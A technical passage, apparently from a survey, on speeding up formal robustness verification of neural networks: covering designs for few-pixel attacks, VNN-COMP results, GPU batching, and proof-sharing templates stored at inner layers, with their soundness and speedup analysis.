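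A similar problem arises in verifying conventional programs each time a programmer edits the code, and researchers have developed many ways to reuse the earlier proof. One common approach gives each function a contract, which states what the function may assume about its inputs and what it must guarantee about its result. The verifier proves each function against its own contract. If a programmer rewrites one function but leaves its contract unchanged, the verifier has to recheck only that function, because the proofs of the others relied on its contract, not its code.

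Ugare and colleagues see the scope of updates as the main difference between software and neural networks. A typical software edit affects a small part of a large program, whereas most network updates change weights across one or many layers. A trained network also has no contracts between its parts. In an ACAS Xu network, each hidden neuron after the first layer takes input from all 50 neurons in the layer before it, so changing a single weight in the first layer affects one neuron there and can affect all 50 in the next. Quantisation can change nearly all of the network's 13,305 weights and biases at once.

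A slightly perturbed network usually behaves much like the original on most inputs, whereas a one-character edit can completely change what a program does. Ugare and colleagues therefore expect the proofs for the two networks to be closely related, even though none of the bounds carry over. They describe the difficulty as deciding which information to pass on and how to use it.

### How one requirement becomes hundreds of queries

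Repeated work also arises when the network stays the same. Suppose an image classifier must give the right answer even if dirt on the lens covers any 2×2 square of pixels, which may then take any values. For one position of the square, the input region is a box in which those four pixels vary from 0 to 1 and the others stay fixed. The smallest box that includes every position lets all the pixels vary, so it contains every possible image, and no useful property holds on it.

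The verifier therefore needs one query per position. A 28×28 image, as in the MNIST collection of handwritten digits, has 27 × 27 = 729 positions for the square. A 32×32 image, as in the CIFAR-10 collection of colour photographs, has 31 × 31 = 961. Checking all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images would take 9.61 million queries. Many of these are nearly identical, because moving the square by one pixel leaves two of its four pixels in place.

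The verifier splits other requirements in the same way. For rotations or changes in brightness, it divides the range of angles or brightness levels into smaller intervals and checks each one. Earlier experiments on reuse usually involved a few hundred queries per image, according to *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (Das, Ugare and colleagues, 2026).

### Covering designs for changes to a few pixels

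The numbers become much larger if the changed pixels need not be adjacent. An attacker can choose four pixels of a 28×28 image in about 16 billion ways, five in 2.4 trillion, and six in 320 trillion. Shapira, Wiesel and colleagues (2024), in *Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs*, consider running a separate query for each choice infeasible for more than two pixels.

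Verifiers avoid this by checking larger sets of pixels. If a network is robust when 50 particular pixels vary freely, it is also robust when any four of those 50 vary. One successful query therefore covers all 230,300 choices of four pixels from that set. To cover the whole image, the verifier needs a covering design, which is a collection of such sets, called blocks, where every choice of four pixels lies inside at least one block.

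A small example has seven points, labelled A to G, and blocks of three:

ABC, ADF, AEG, BDG, BEF, CDE, CFG

Every pair of points appears in one of these blocks. If the points were pixels and the attacker could change two of them, seven queries would replace the 21 needed to check each pair separately.

Covering every choice of four changed pixels in a 28×28 image takes at least about 3.2 million blocks of 20 pixels, 68,000 blocks of 50 or 9,900 blocks of 80. These minimums are the total number of four-pixel choices divided by the number that one block covers. Larger blocks mean fewer queries, but each query lets more pixels vary, so the bounds are looser and the verifier fails more often.

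Calzone, one of the first tools to use this method for neural networks, begins by estimating the best block sizes. It takes 400 random sets of pixels for every block size up to 99 and runs a fast incomplete verifier, GPUPoly, on each. These trials alone amount to nearly 40,000 queries per image. Calzone then chooses a sequence of decreasing block sizes and tries to verify the blocks of the first covering. When GPUPoly fails on a block, Calzone covers it with smaller blocks and tries those. If GPUPoly fails on a block that has only as many pixels as the attacker may change, an exact solver decides the case. The image is robust once no blocks remain to be verified.

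Mathematicians don't know the smallest covering for most combinations of image size, block size and number of changed pixels. For four changed pixels, Calzone's coverings are about four times as large as the Schönheim bound, a theoretical minimum, and for five they are 8.4 times as large. With five, Calzone often fails to finish one image within five hours.

Shapira and colleagues' own tool, CoVerD, uses fewer blocks. Finite geometry provides very small coverings, including the seven-point example, but only for certain numbers of points, which do not include 784 or 1,024 pixels. CoVerD therefore takes a geometric covering for a larger number of points and deletes the surplus points from every block. Keeping only points A to D of the example leaves ABC, AD, BD, CD and three single-point blocks. The remaining blocks differ in size but still cover every pair. Because the Schönheim bound applies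 only to blocks of equal size, CoVerD's coverings can go below it, by 8% for four pixels and 15% for five. On robust images, CoVerD was on average 2.8 times as fast as Calzone for four pixels and 5.1 times as fast for five. It also proved some six-pixel cases within 42 minutes.

FocusBranch, the tool from Deng and colleagues, goes further by letting a single query cover changes outside the block. One query might allow any change to pixel 17 together with changes to at most four other pixels anywhere in the image, which covers about 15.5 billion choices of five pixels. If the verifier could prove the equivalent query for each of the 784 pixels, it would need no other queries.

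A simple calculation makes such queries possible. Once the verifier has reduced the network to a linear lower bound, it calculates how much each pixel could lower that bound and adds up the largest reductions. If four pixels could lower it by 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the attacker may change only two, the bound falls by at most 0.8, compared with 1.1 for a box in which all four vary. With five changed pixels, FocusBranch verified 87.2% of the candidate cases on fully connected networks in an average of 75 seconds, and 85.9% on convolutional networks in an average of 151 seconds. The best earlier tool, an extension of CoVerD that also uses this calculation, verified 42.5% and 61.4% respectively.

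FocusBranch gained this much by dividing the requirement into better queries, without reusing any proof. A reuse method tested on Calzone's coverings might save far less on the fewer queries that FocusBranch needs.

### Many cheap queries or a few very hard ones

An incomplete verifier does much the same calculation for every query on a given network, so the total time is easy to predict. Das and colleagues model it as r·L·ν, where r is the number of queries, L the number of layers and ν the time per layer. On Singh and colleagues' network with 34,688 hidden neurons, checking all 729 positions of a 2×2 square on one image would take about an hour with zonotopes, at 5 seconds per query, and about ten hours with DeepPoly, at 50 seconds per query. Verifying a covering with 68,000 blocks would have to average about 0.26 seconds per block to finish within five hours on a single processor.

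Complete verifiers are much less predictable. König (2025), in *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, ran eight of them on 79 networks, with 100 images per network and a limit of one hour per query. The study used about 16 years of processor time and one year of graphics processor (GPU) time. On the MNIST networks with ReLU neurons, α,β-CROWN solved 2,247 of 2,500 queries. It averaged 96 seconds per query over the 2,308 queries that at least one GPU tool solved, with each timeout counted as an hour.

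That average is misleading because it comes almost entirely from timeouts. α,β-CROWN reached the one-hour limit on 61 of the 2,308 queries, and those 61 hours make up about 99% of its total time. The queries it solved took roughly one second each. MN-BaB, the next best tool, averaged 325 seconds per query, but about 98% of its total time came from 205 timeouts. Timeouts made up a smaller share for BaDNB on the CIFAR-10 networks, about 42% of the time, and the queries it solved took a little over a minute each on average.

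Newer tools and networks have not removed the problem. Ladner and colleagues describe a test of α,β-CROWN on six image classifiers. Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University produced the classifiers with certified training, which optimises provable bounds so that the finished network is easier to verify. α,β-CROWN ran 10,000 queries per classifier, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each, and failed to settle 2,994 of the 60,000, or 5%. These unfinished queries alone took almost 35 days of computing time.

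The share of timeouts ranged from 1.3% to 14.3%, depending on the network. The network with the most timeouts classified 85.4% of test images correctly, slightly more than a narrower version trained for the same task. But the verifier could prove robustness for only 60.3% of the images on the wider network, compared with 66.0% on the narrower one. It is impossible to tell from these results whether the wider network is less robust or the verifier ran out of time on it more often.

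The two patterns of running time call for different kinds of reuse. For an incomplete verifier, reuse has to save a little time on a large share of the queries. For a complete verifier, it has to help with the few queries that would otherwise take an hour or never finish. Speeding up the easy queries saves little. If α,β-CROWN had solved its 2,247 MNIST queries twice as fast, its total time would have fallen by less than 1%.

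### What the best tools can solve

The most useful comparison of current verifiers is VNN-COMP, a competition held every year since 2020. The organisers run all the tools on rented machines of equal cost. A correct proof or counterexample earns ten points, and a wrong answer loses 150. Each benchmark is a set of related queries whose time limits normally add up to no more than six hours.

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), describes a competition between seven tools on 16 regular and nine additional benchmarks. α,β-CROWN came first with 2,575 regular queries solved, followed by NeuralSAT with 2,437 and PyRAT with 2,092. In 2026, 13 tools competed on 24 regular benchmarks, with 3,373 queries on 467 networks. α,β-CROWN won again, solving 3,164 queries (94%). Vibecheck solved 92%, PyRAT 79% and NeuralSAT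 78%.

Vibecheck, which came second, is new. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

Networks in the competition range from about 100 parameters to 138 million. The smallest are artificial networks that encode logic formulas to test the verifiers themselves, and the largest is an image classifier called VGGNet-16. Four of the 2026 benchmarks show how much difficulty varies. The last column gives the results of SuperSimple, the minimal tool that never splits a problem.

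| Benchmark | Networks | Queries | Time limit per query | Solved by the best tool | Solved by SuperSimple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 45 fully connected, 13,000 parameters each | 186 | 116 s | 100% | 49% |
| CORA | 9 fully connected, 0.6 to 1.1 million parameters | 180 | 30 s | 84% | 82% |
| CIFAR-100 | 2 convolutional, 2.5 and 3.8 million parameters | 200 | 100 s | 80% | 17% |
| Challenging certified training | 6 convolutional | 60 | 360 s on average | 63% | 18% |

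These percentages don't show how a verifier would do on a typical project, because benchmark proposers often remove easy queries. The α,β-CROWN team, for example, excluded CIFAR-100 images that basic bound propagation could verify. The certified training benchmark deliberately includes queries that α,β-CROWN had failed to solve in 1,000 seconds. On the other hand, developers can tune their tools to the benchmarks in advance. König used default settings because most engineers would, and found that no single verifier was best everywhere.

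SuperSimple solved 46% of all regular queries. It found 1,007 counterexamples, about 85% as many as α,β-CROWN, but only 544 proofs, or 27% as many. It recorded results on fewer benchmarks, which explains part of the gap. Even so, the search tree seems to matter much more for proving true properties than for refuting false ones. Savings from reusing trees should therefore come mainly from proofs.

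A fresh run on a small network is now fairly quick. When researchers first verified the ACAS Xu properties, the queries took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT each solved all 186 queries within the limit of 116 seconds per query, so the whole set took less than six hours. If the 5,400 queries of the hypothetical project in the previous section were equally hard, one machine could solve them all within about a week. Seven tools also solved every query in a Collins Aerospace benchmark of networks that estimate the remaining life of aircraft parts. A team with networks like these may not need proof reuse unless it updates them often or has many more properties to check.

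### How graphics processors handle many cases at once

Kaulen and colleagues observed in 2025 that the best tools were converging on linear bound propagation with branch and bound, run on GPUs. The 2026 results confirmed this, and the top eight tools all used the competition's GPU machine. PyRAT, which came third in 2025 on a machine without a GPU, also switched to the GPU machine.

GPUs suit this work because bound propagation consists largely of multiplying weights by bounds. For one query, the bounds at a layer form a list of numbers. Every query uses the same network, so for 729 positions of a square, the verifier can place 729 lists side by side and multiply the whole table by the weights in one operation. A single small query would leave most of a GPU's thousands of arithmetic units idle, so adding queries to the batch takes little extra time until all the units are in use.

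The same technique works within one query, because the open cases in a search tree share the network's weights and differ only in the phases the verifier has fixed. CORA, for example, performs all its operations on such batches.

Memory limits the size of a batch. For the network with 34,688 hidden neurons, storing one interval per neuron takes about 0.3 MB per query, so all 729 queries would need only about 200 MB. Storing two linear bounds per neuron in terms of the 784 inputs would take about 218 MB per query, so the competition's 24 GB GPU could hold about 110 queries at a time. A verifier can reduce memory use by processing one layer at a time, but larger networks still require smaller batches.

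Batching makes it harder for reuse to save time. For example, a GPU that processes 100 queries per pass needs eight passes for 729 queries. If stored proofs settle 25 of them, the remaining 704 still take eight passes, so the verifier saves no time and spends some looking up the proofs. If reuse settles 400, the remaining 329 take four passes. Methods that settle queries halfway through the network also leave gaps in the batch until the verifier regroups the unfinished queries.

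Comparisons with older tools also need to account for how each tool uses its hardware. König points out that GPU verifiers normally devote the whole processor to one query, whereas CPU verifiers can run a separate query on each core. On a 32-core machine, a CPU tool that takes 51 minutes per query completes as many queries per hour as a GPU tool that takes 96 seconds. Reuse can look much more effective against a baseline that runs one query at a time on one core than against one that uses all the hardware.

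VNN-COMP runs each query separately, so it doesn't measure how well tools handle hundreds of similar queries together. In both 2025 and 2026, the organisers listed a batch-processing mode as an idea for future competitions.

Fresh runs get faster every year. Clip-and-Verify, a method added to α,β-CROWN in 2025, eliminates parts of a case that cannot contain a violation. Its paper reports that it can cut both problem size and running time by more than half on one type of control problem. A reuse method that doubled the speed of a 2022 verifier may therefore be slower than a current tool that starts from scratch, unless engineers can build the same reuse into the newer tool.

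## Storing a proved region inside the network and matching new queries to it

The 729 queries for a 2×2 square of dirt on one handwritten digit all run on the same network and require the same output class. Their input regions differ by only a few pixels, and the abstract states the verifier computes for them can overlap heavily after a layer or two. To use this overlap, Fischer and colleagues prove that every point in one fairly large set of values at an inner layer leads to a correct output, and store that set as a template. If a later query's abstract state at that layer lies inside the template, the verifier can stop.

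### Queries that overlap only inside the network

One specification for an image of a digit might let every pixel change by at most 0.1, while another for the same image lets the four pixels of a 2×2 patch take any value between 0 and 1 and keeps the rest fixed. Neither input region contains the other, because only the second specification allows a patch pixel to turn from black to white, and only the first allows the whole image to brighten slightly.

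At an inner layer, however, the abstract state for the patch may lie inside the abstract state for the whole-image change, which Fischer and colleagues call proof subsumption. The proof for the whole-image change then also covers the patch, because the verifier has already followed the larger set of values from that layer to the output.

To measure how often this happens, they used a robustly trained digit classifier with five layers of 100 neurons and 94% accuracy. They picked 1,000 random images on which a verifier using boxes could prove robustness to the whole-image change, placed a patch at two positions on each, and compared the abstract states layer by layer.

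| Largest change to each pixel of the whole image | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 61.4% | 72.9% | 77.7% | 81.8% | 82.7% |
| 0.2 | 62.9% | 77.1% | 82.4% | 86.1% | 86.6% |

The table gives the share of patches whose abstract state lay inside the other state. With boxes, this share can never fall from one layer to the next, because wider input intervals never produce narrower output intervals. The interesting result is that the share is already high at the first layer.

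Fischer and colleagues offer two explanations, which they call conjecture. One is that abstract states become less precise as they pass through the network, so a large one increasingly covers others. The same imprecision makes it harder to prove anything about the large state. The other is that a network gradually turns pixels into more general features, so the neuron values for two similar-looking digits move closer together with depth. Researchers have observed this for individual images, and Fischer and colleagues suppose that something similar holds for whole regions.

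Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen (2025) provide some independent support for the second explanation in *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks*. They tried to verify several images together. When they merged the regions of similar-looking images at the input, the verifier failed on most of the images. Merging at an inner layer worked much better.

### A template on the small network

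The small network from the first section has h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2), h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2) and y = h1 − h2 + 0.5, and the specification requires y ≥ 0. Suppose the first query lets both inputs vary between 0.4 and 0.6. Interval arithmetic puts h1 in [0.8, 1.2] and h2 in [0, 0.2], so y is at least 0.8 − 0.2 + 0.5 = 1.1.

This leaves room to widen the rectangle. With h1 in [0.4, 1.6] and h2 in [0, 0.9], the smallest possible y is 0.4 − 0.9 + 0.5 = 0, which still meets the requirement. The wider rectangle is the template. It includes some pairs of values that no allowed input produces, but this is harmless because the proof covers them too.

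Now let x1 vary from 0 to 1, with x2 fixed at 0.5. Most of these inputs lie outside the first query's region. In the hidden layer, h1 lies in [0.5, 1.5] and h2 in [0, 0.5], both within the template's intervals. The query matches, so the verifier can report the property as proved without computing y.

If x2 is fixed at 0 instead, both h1 and h2 lie in [0, 1]. The lower end of h1 is below 0.4 and the upper end of h2 is above 0.9, so the query does not match. The verifier then has to continue as usual, because a failed match doesn't show that the property is false. Intervals would return "unknown", with a lower bound of −0.5. Zonotopes settle the query because both neurons output x1 when x2 = 0, so the two terms cancel and y is exactly 0.5.

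### How the verifier builds a template

Ideally, a verifier limited to a few templates would choose those that contain the abstract states of as many queries as possible, subject to each template being provable. Fischer and colleagues don't attempt this exactly, since merely checking one candidate is itself an NP-complete verification problem. They build each template from a whole-image change, which their measurements had shown to cover many patches, in three steps:

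1. The verifier searches for the largest ε at which it can prove that the image keeps its class when every pixel changes by at most ε. It uses binary search, halving the range of candidate values after each attempt.
2. It takes the zonotope from this proof at the chosen layer and replaces it with the smallest box that contains it.
3. It multiplies the widths of the box by a common factor β, keeping the centre fixed, and searches for the largest β at which it can still prove the output condition from this layer onwards. The rescaled box is the template.

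The third step is necessary because the box is usually larger than the zonotope, and the extra points may spoil the proof. The small network shows this. With ε = 0.5 around the centre x1 = x2 = 0.5, the region is the whole square of allowed inputs, for which the zonotope from the first section, h1 = 1 + 0.5·e1 + 0.5·e2 and h2 = 0.25 + 0.25·e1 − 0.25·e2 + 0.25·e3, only just proves the property. The half-width of the box for each neuron is the sum of the absolute values of its coefficients, so h1 lies in 1 ± 1 and h2 in 0.25 ± 0.75. The box has lost the shared error terms, and its lowest y is 0 − 1 + 0.5 = −0.5. After scaling by β, the lowest y is (1 − β) − (0.25 + 0.75·β) + 0.5 = 1.25 − 1.75·β. This reaches 0 at β = 5/7, which gives a template of roughly h1 in [0.29, 1.71] and h2 in [−0.29, 0.79]. (The proof at ε = 0.5 already covers every allowed input, so nobody would need a template here.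 The numbers only illustrate the steps.)

Binary search may miss the largest provable ε, because a zonotope proof can fail at one ε and succeed at a slightly larger one. This can happen because the lines that enclose each ReLU curve move when the interval changes. At worst, the search produces a smaller template that matches fewer queries, since the verifier proves every template before storing it.

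The verifier can use the same search for ε for several layers. It takes a box from the proof at each chosen layer and finds a separate β for it. The verifier first compares a later query with the template at the earliest of these layers. If the query doesn't match, the verifier propagates it to the next chosen layer and tries again.

Fischer and colleagues also tried masks, which allow changes of at most ε in only part of the image. Because fewer pixels vary, the provable ε can be larger, and the template has a different shape. They compared a single template for the whole image, two templates for a 6×6 centre and the border around it, and four templates for the quarters of the image. On a digit classifier with seven layers of 200 neurons, and templates at the second and third layers, 94.1% of patch queries matched with one template, 94.6% with two and 95.0% with four. The gain was too small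 to justify the extra templates.

A template centred on the original image is of little use for rotations, because an image rotated by 30 degrees is not close to the original pixel by pixel. When the range of angles is wide, Fischer and colleagues divide it into equal parts and build one template around the image rotated to the middle of each part. Additional templates raised the match rate much more for rotations than for patches.

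### How many patch queries match

The match rate depends heavily on the layer where the template is stored. With one template per image, 18.6% of patch queries on the seven-layer digit classifier matched at layer 1, 85.6% at layer 2 and 94.1% at layer 3. From layer 4 onwards, the rate stayed between 95% and 96%. Ordinary verification proved 97.0% of these queries, so templates at layer 3 matched almost all the queries that could be proved.

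On a network of the same size for CIFAR-10 photographs, the match rate was 0.1% at layer 1, 27.1% at layer 2 and about 34% from layer 3 onwards. Ordinary verification proved only 42.2% of the queries. The network classified fewer than half of the test images correctly, and a template can't help with an image the network misclassifies. The template at layer 3 matched about four fifths of the queries that could be proved.

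A match at an early layer lets the verifier skip more of the network, but a template at a late layer matches more queries, so the layer that saves the most time balances these two effects.

Some queries fail to match only because the verifier overestimates their abstract states. *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks* (Cheng and Yan, 2020), which described an earlier form of this reuse, considers a vehicle whose network has been verified for one range of inputs and then meets data slightly outside it. The paper's example network has two inputs between −1 and 1, and the stored interval for a neuron in its second layer is [0, 12]. Raising the upper limit of both inputs to 1.1 widens the computed interval to [0, 12.4], which no longer fits. But an exact solver applied to just the first two layers finds that the neuron never exceeds 6.2, so its values stay within the stored interval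 and the rest of the old proof still applies.

Cheng and Yan store the abstract states from the first proof unchanged. Fischer and colleagues enlarge them as far as the proof allows, and compare queries using ordinary bounds instead of an exact solver. This comparison misses some matches but suits a setting with hundreds of queries per image, where each one must take very little computation.

### Why the template is a box

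Checking a query against a box takes two comparisons per neuron, or 400 for a layer of 200 neurons, while propagating the query through the next layer of the same size involves 40,000 weights.

The query's abstract state can be a zonotope, because the difficulty of the test depends only on the shape of the template. If the template is a box, it sets separate limits for each neuron, and the verifier can check each limit by finding the query's extreme value for that neuron. Eisenbrand, Rothvoss and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Zonotope Containment via Adaptive Gaussian Sampling*, note that the same approach works in polynomial time whenever the outer set is given as a list of linear inequalities. But converting a zonotope into such a list can produce exponentially many inequalities.

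*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) shows that deciding whether one zonotope lies inside another is coNP-hard, so there is probably no efficient general algorithm for it. Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard assumption that 3-SAT takes exponential time, simple enumeration is essentially the best possible method. The proof relies on a close correspondence between zonotope containment and the verification of ReLU networks with one hidden layer. A verifier with zonotope templates would thus have to solve a hard verification problem to check whether it can skip the rest of a proof.

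This applies only to exact answers. Kulmburg, Schäfer and Althoff (2024), in *Approximability of the Containment Problem for Zonotopes and Ellipsotopes*, analyse a popular approximate test from Sadraddini and Tedrake's *Linear Encodings for Polytope Containment Problems* (2019). The test requires solving one linear program. It can give false negatives but never false positives, and it is surprisingly accurate in practice. False negatives would be acceptable for proof reuse, since they would only lead to missed matches.

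Fischer and colleagues reject linear programs for DeepPoly's shapes as too slow in practice, and the same objection applies here. Their ordinary verifier needed only about 3 milliseconds for a whole patch query on the digit classifier, which leaves little time to solve a linear program for every query.

Eisenbrand and colleagues' algorithm would be slower still. It tests many individual points for membership in the outer set, and when that set is a zonotope, each test requires solving a linear program. Its guarantee is the best possible for polynomial-time methods that rely only on such tests, but it is too weak for matching. For a layer of d neurons, the algorithm is sure to confirm a match only if the query's state would still fit after being enlarged by a factor that grows with √(d / log d), which is about 6 for 200 neurons, ignoring constant factors. The algorithm is also randomised and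 has a small probability of wrongly reporting containment, so a verifier that relied on it would no longer be sound.

### Why a match is a valid proof

Fischer and colleagues prove two theorems about the method. The first is that verification with templates is sound if the ordinary verifier is sound and every point in every template leads to an output that meets the condition.

If a query matches no template, the ordinary verifier finishes the verification, and its answer is sound by assumption. If the query matches a template at layer k, the verifier's soundness ensures that every allowed input produces values at layer k that lie in the query's abstract state. The abstract state lies inside the template, and every point in the template leads to an acceptable output, so the network meets the specification on every allowed input.

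Whether a match is correct depends only on the proof for the layers after k, not on how the template was found. A clumsy search or a badly chosen mask can make a template useless, but it can't make a match wrong. The proof also doesn't depend on the layers before k, so it still holds if those layers change.

The proof depends on the output condition, so a template proved for "the digit 7 scores highest" can't support a query that requires the digit 3 to score highest. A match never refutes a property, so templates can't speed up the search for counterexamples.

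The second theorem concerns precision. With templates, the verifier can still prove everything it could prove without them, provided that it can stop after layer k, resume from the stored abstract state and reach the same result as in an uninterrupted run. It proves a query at once if the query matches a template, and otherwise verifies it exactly as it would have without templates.

The verifier must therefore keep the query's zonotope and use the surrounding box only for the comparison. If it continued from the box after the failed match on the small network's query with x2 = 0, it would compute a lower bound of −0.5 and return "unknown", although it could prove y = 0.5 from the zonotope.

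The condition holds for any verifier that computes each layer's abstract state only from the states of earlier layers, including all the verifiers Fischer and colleagues consider. For other verifiers, rerunning an unmatched query from the input restores the lost precision but takes more time.

Templates could even increase precision. If a slower, more precise verifier proved the templates, a fast verifier could use them to settle queries that it could not settle alone. Fischer and colleagues leave this possibility for later work because they expect it to need a quite different way of building templates.

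### Which queries one template can cover

A template needs to be wide enough to contain many queries and narrow enough to be provable. Das and colleagues attribute much of the conflict between these aims to unstable neurons. A template's interval for each neuron includes the intervals of all the queries it contains, so a neuron that is unstable in any of those queries is also unstable in the template.

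Suppose that 20 queries each have ten unstable neurons in a layer of 200. A template covering all 20 might need only ten unstable neurons if the queries share the same ten, but it needs all 200 if no two queries have any in common. The verifier must approximate each unstable neuron, and with 200 of them the output bounds will probably be too loose to prove anything.

Das and colleagues call a neuron jointly stable if it is stable in at least a given fraction of the queries, and they measure the share of such neurons in each layer. They tested networks with seven layers of 200 neurons, trained with six methods, on digits and photographs. For each image, they generated 1,000 queries, each letting between 1 and 30 random pixels vary, and compared them with a single template. At the first layer, the share of jointly stable neurons usually fell quickly as the required fraction of queries rose,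 and few queries matched the template. At later layers, the share fell less and more queries matched.

Match rates were also generally higher for networks with certified training than for networks with standard training or training against attacks found by search. But certified methods varied. At the second layer of the digit classifiers, one reached a match rate of roughly 80% and another stayed below 60%.

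Joint stability does not guarantee a match. On photographs, networks without certified training had many jointly stable neurons in their early layers, but hardly any queries matched. A neuron can be active in two queries but take values around 1 in the first and around 5 in the second, so a template built for one query may not contain the other.

How neurons are connected also matters. Suppose a first-layer neuron in a fully connected digit classifier has 784 weights, all of size w. If the four pixels in a 2×2 patch can each vary from 0 to 1, the neuron's weighted sum can vary by up to 4w. If all 784 pixels can vary by 0.1 in either direction, the sum can vary by about 157w. Real weights are uneven, and every neuron in the layer has to fit, but this calculation suggests why the small whole-image change so often contained the patch.

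In a convolutional network, each neuron in the first layer takes input from only a small part of the image. If that part is 3×3 pixels and includes the whole patch, the patch still gives a range of width 4w, but the whole-image change gives only 1.8w. The patch therefore can't match at this layer. Fischer and colleagues expect proof sharing to be difficult in such networks until a later layer combines information from larger parts of the image, by which point less of the network is left to skip.

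### Templates from training images for inputs not yet seen

Each template so far belongs to one image, and the verifier builds it just before checking that image. Fischer and colleagues also build templates offline, from training images, for use on images the verifier has not yet seen. The input regions around different images usually do not overlap. According to Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen, even the two closest images in the MNIST test set differ by 0.33 in at least one pixel, so regions with ε = 0.1 never overlap. Any match between different images therefore depends on the network mapping them to similar values.

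The method first verifies the regions around up to several thousand training images and keeps the abstract states at the chosen layers. Fischer and colleagues cluster similar states and merge each cluster into a larger set, because storing every state as a separate template would make matching slow, and most templates would cover little beyond their own image. Merging only similar states keeps the sets small, since a set that spans two distant states also contains everything between them. Each cluster must also contain states from only one class, because a template can prove only one output condition.

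A box that merges two safe boxes may still include unsafe points. In the small network, suppose one training region has both inputs in [0, 0.2], which gives h1 in [0, 0.4] and h2 in [0, 0.2]. Another has x1 in [0.8, 1] and x2 in [0, 0.2], which gives h1 in [0.8, 1.2] and h2 in [0.6, 1]. Everywhere in these two boxes, y ≥ 0.3. The smallest box around both has h1 in [0, 1.2] and h2 in [0, 1], and its corner at h1 = 0, h2 = 1 gives y = −0.5.

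The unsafe corner of the merged box can be removed with a half-space cut, a linear constraint on the neurons, which here is h2 − h1 ≤ 0.2. Both original boxes satisfy this constraint, so the cut keeps all of the original states, whereas shrinking the merged box would lose parts of them. With the cut, y is at least 0.3 throughout the merged set. A new query with x1 in [0.4, 0.6] and x2 in [0, 0.2] has h1 in [0.4, 0.8] and h2 in [0.2, 0.6]. It matches because it lies inside the merged box and h2 − h1 is at most 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, even though its inputs overlap with neither training region.

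Matching is still fast with such cuts, because the verifier needs only one weighted sum over the neurons per constraint to compute the largest value that the query's intervals allow. Finding a good cut is harder in a real network than in this example, where only a linear output follows the hidden layer. When several ReLU layers follow, the unsafe points can form a complicated shape, and a cut that removes one of them may leave others. An exact verifier therefore checks each finished template. This check is slow, but it runs once per template rather than once per query.

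Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen criticise the offline method because generating the templates takes hours and takes no account of the images that the team later wants to verify. They also object that the method helps only if those images produce abstract states similar to those of the training images. A camera that encounters fog for the first time might produce very few matches. This would waste time, but by the soundness theorem it would not make any proof wrong.

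They also object that the method relies on incomplete verification, so a designer comparing two networks may get "unknown" for many images and draw the wrong conclusion about which is more robust. The precision theorem weakens this objection, since the ordinary verifier would also return "unknown" for those images without templates. Still, these templates don't help a team that needs a definite answer for every query.

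BaVerLy shares work between images without storing templates for later use. It groups the images to be verified so that those in each group activate similar neurons. It propagates each image's region separately to an inner layer, merges the resulting states and runs a complete solver on the merged set. If the solver proves the property, every image in the group is robust. Otherwise the solver identifies one suspect image, and BaVerLy checks it separately and continues with the rest of the group. BaVerLy adjusts the group size as it runs, and was on average 2.3 times as fast as verifying the images one by one.

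## How much time templates save and when they waste it

When a query matches a template, the verifier skips the remaining layers of the network. But it also has to build the templates and compare every query with them, including those that don't match. In tests on digit and photo classifiers, templates made verification nearly three times as fast in the best case and slowed it down in others.

### A formula for the speedup

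Fischer and colleagues derived a simple model of verification time with templates in 2022, and Das and colleagues use an equivalent one. Suppose the verifier must settle r queries about one image on a network with L layers, and each layer takes time ν per query. Without templates, the total time is r·L·ν.

With m templates stored at layer k, the verifier spends its time on four tasks:

- Building the templates takes λ·m·L·ν, where λ is the number of ordinary queries that would take as long as building one template.
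- Propagating every query as far as layer k takes r·k·ν.
- Comparing every query with the templates takes r·η·m, where η is the time for one comparison.
- A share ρ of the queries match and stop at layer k. Propagating the others through the remaining layers takes r·(1 − ρ)·(L − k)·ν.

Dividing the time without templates by the sum of these four gives the speedup S:

S = 1 / (1 + λm/r + ηm/(Lν) − ρ(L − k)/L)

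The terms λm/r and ηm/(Lν) are the overhead of building and comparing, as shares of the original running time. The term ρ(L − k)/L is the share of the work that matches save. Templates pay off only if this saving exceeds the overhead, so the match rate has to be higher than

ρ_min = (λm/r + ηm/(Lν)) · L/(L − k)

On the digit classifier with seven layers of 200 neurons, 85.6% of the queries for 2×2 patches matched a single template at layer 2. Each match skips the remaining five layers, so the matches save 0.856 · 5/7, or 61%, of the work. With no overhead, the speedup would be 1/(1 − 0.61), or about 2.6. Fischer and colleagues measured a speedup of 1.83, from 2.10 seconds per image without the template to 1.15 seconds with it.

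Their other measurements account for most of the difference. Propagating a query to layer 2 took about 34% of the time for a full query, rather than the two sevenths (29%) used in the formula. The first layer is probably slower because it has 784 inputs and the later ones have 200. This lowers the ceiling from 2.6 to 2.3. Building the template took almost 3% of the original running time and the comparisons about 2.5%, which brings the expected speedup down to 2.0. About 5% of the original time remains unexplained.

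These figures also give a rough idea of when templates save time. Building one template took as long as about 20 ordinary queries, because the binary searches call the verifier repeatedly. At the match rate above, a template at layer 2 makes up for that time after about 35 queries, far fewer than the 729 patch positions in an image. With a total overhead of 5%, templates save time on this network only if the match rate exceeds 7% at layer 2, 12% at layer 4 or 35% at layer 6, where a match skips only one layer.

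### Early layers save the most but match the least

The same experiment shows that it is hard to get both a high match rate and a large saving per match. The table gives results for one template at each of the first four layers. The last column gives Fischer and colleagues' estimate of the speedup if every query matched, counting the time for building and comparing.

| Template at layer | Work skipped by a match, from the formula | Queries matched | Measured speedup | Speedup if every query matched |
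|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86% | 18.6% | 1.08 | 3.75 |
| 2 | 71% | 85.6% | 1.83 | 2.51 |
| 3 | 57% | 94.1% | 1.72 | 1.92 |
| 4 | 43% | 95.2% | 1.49 | 1.56 |

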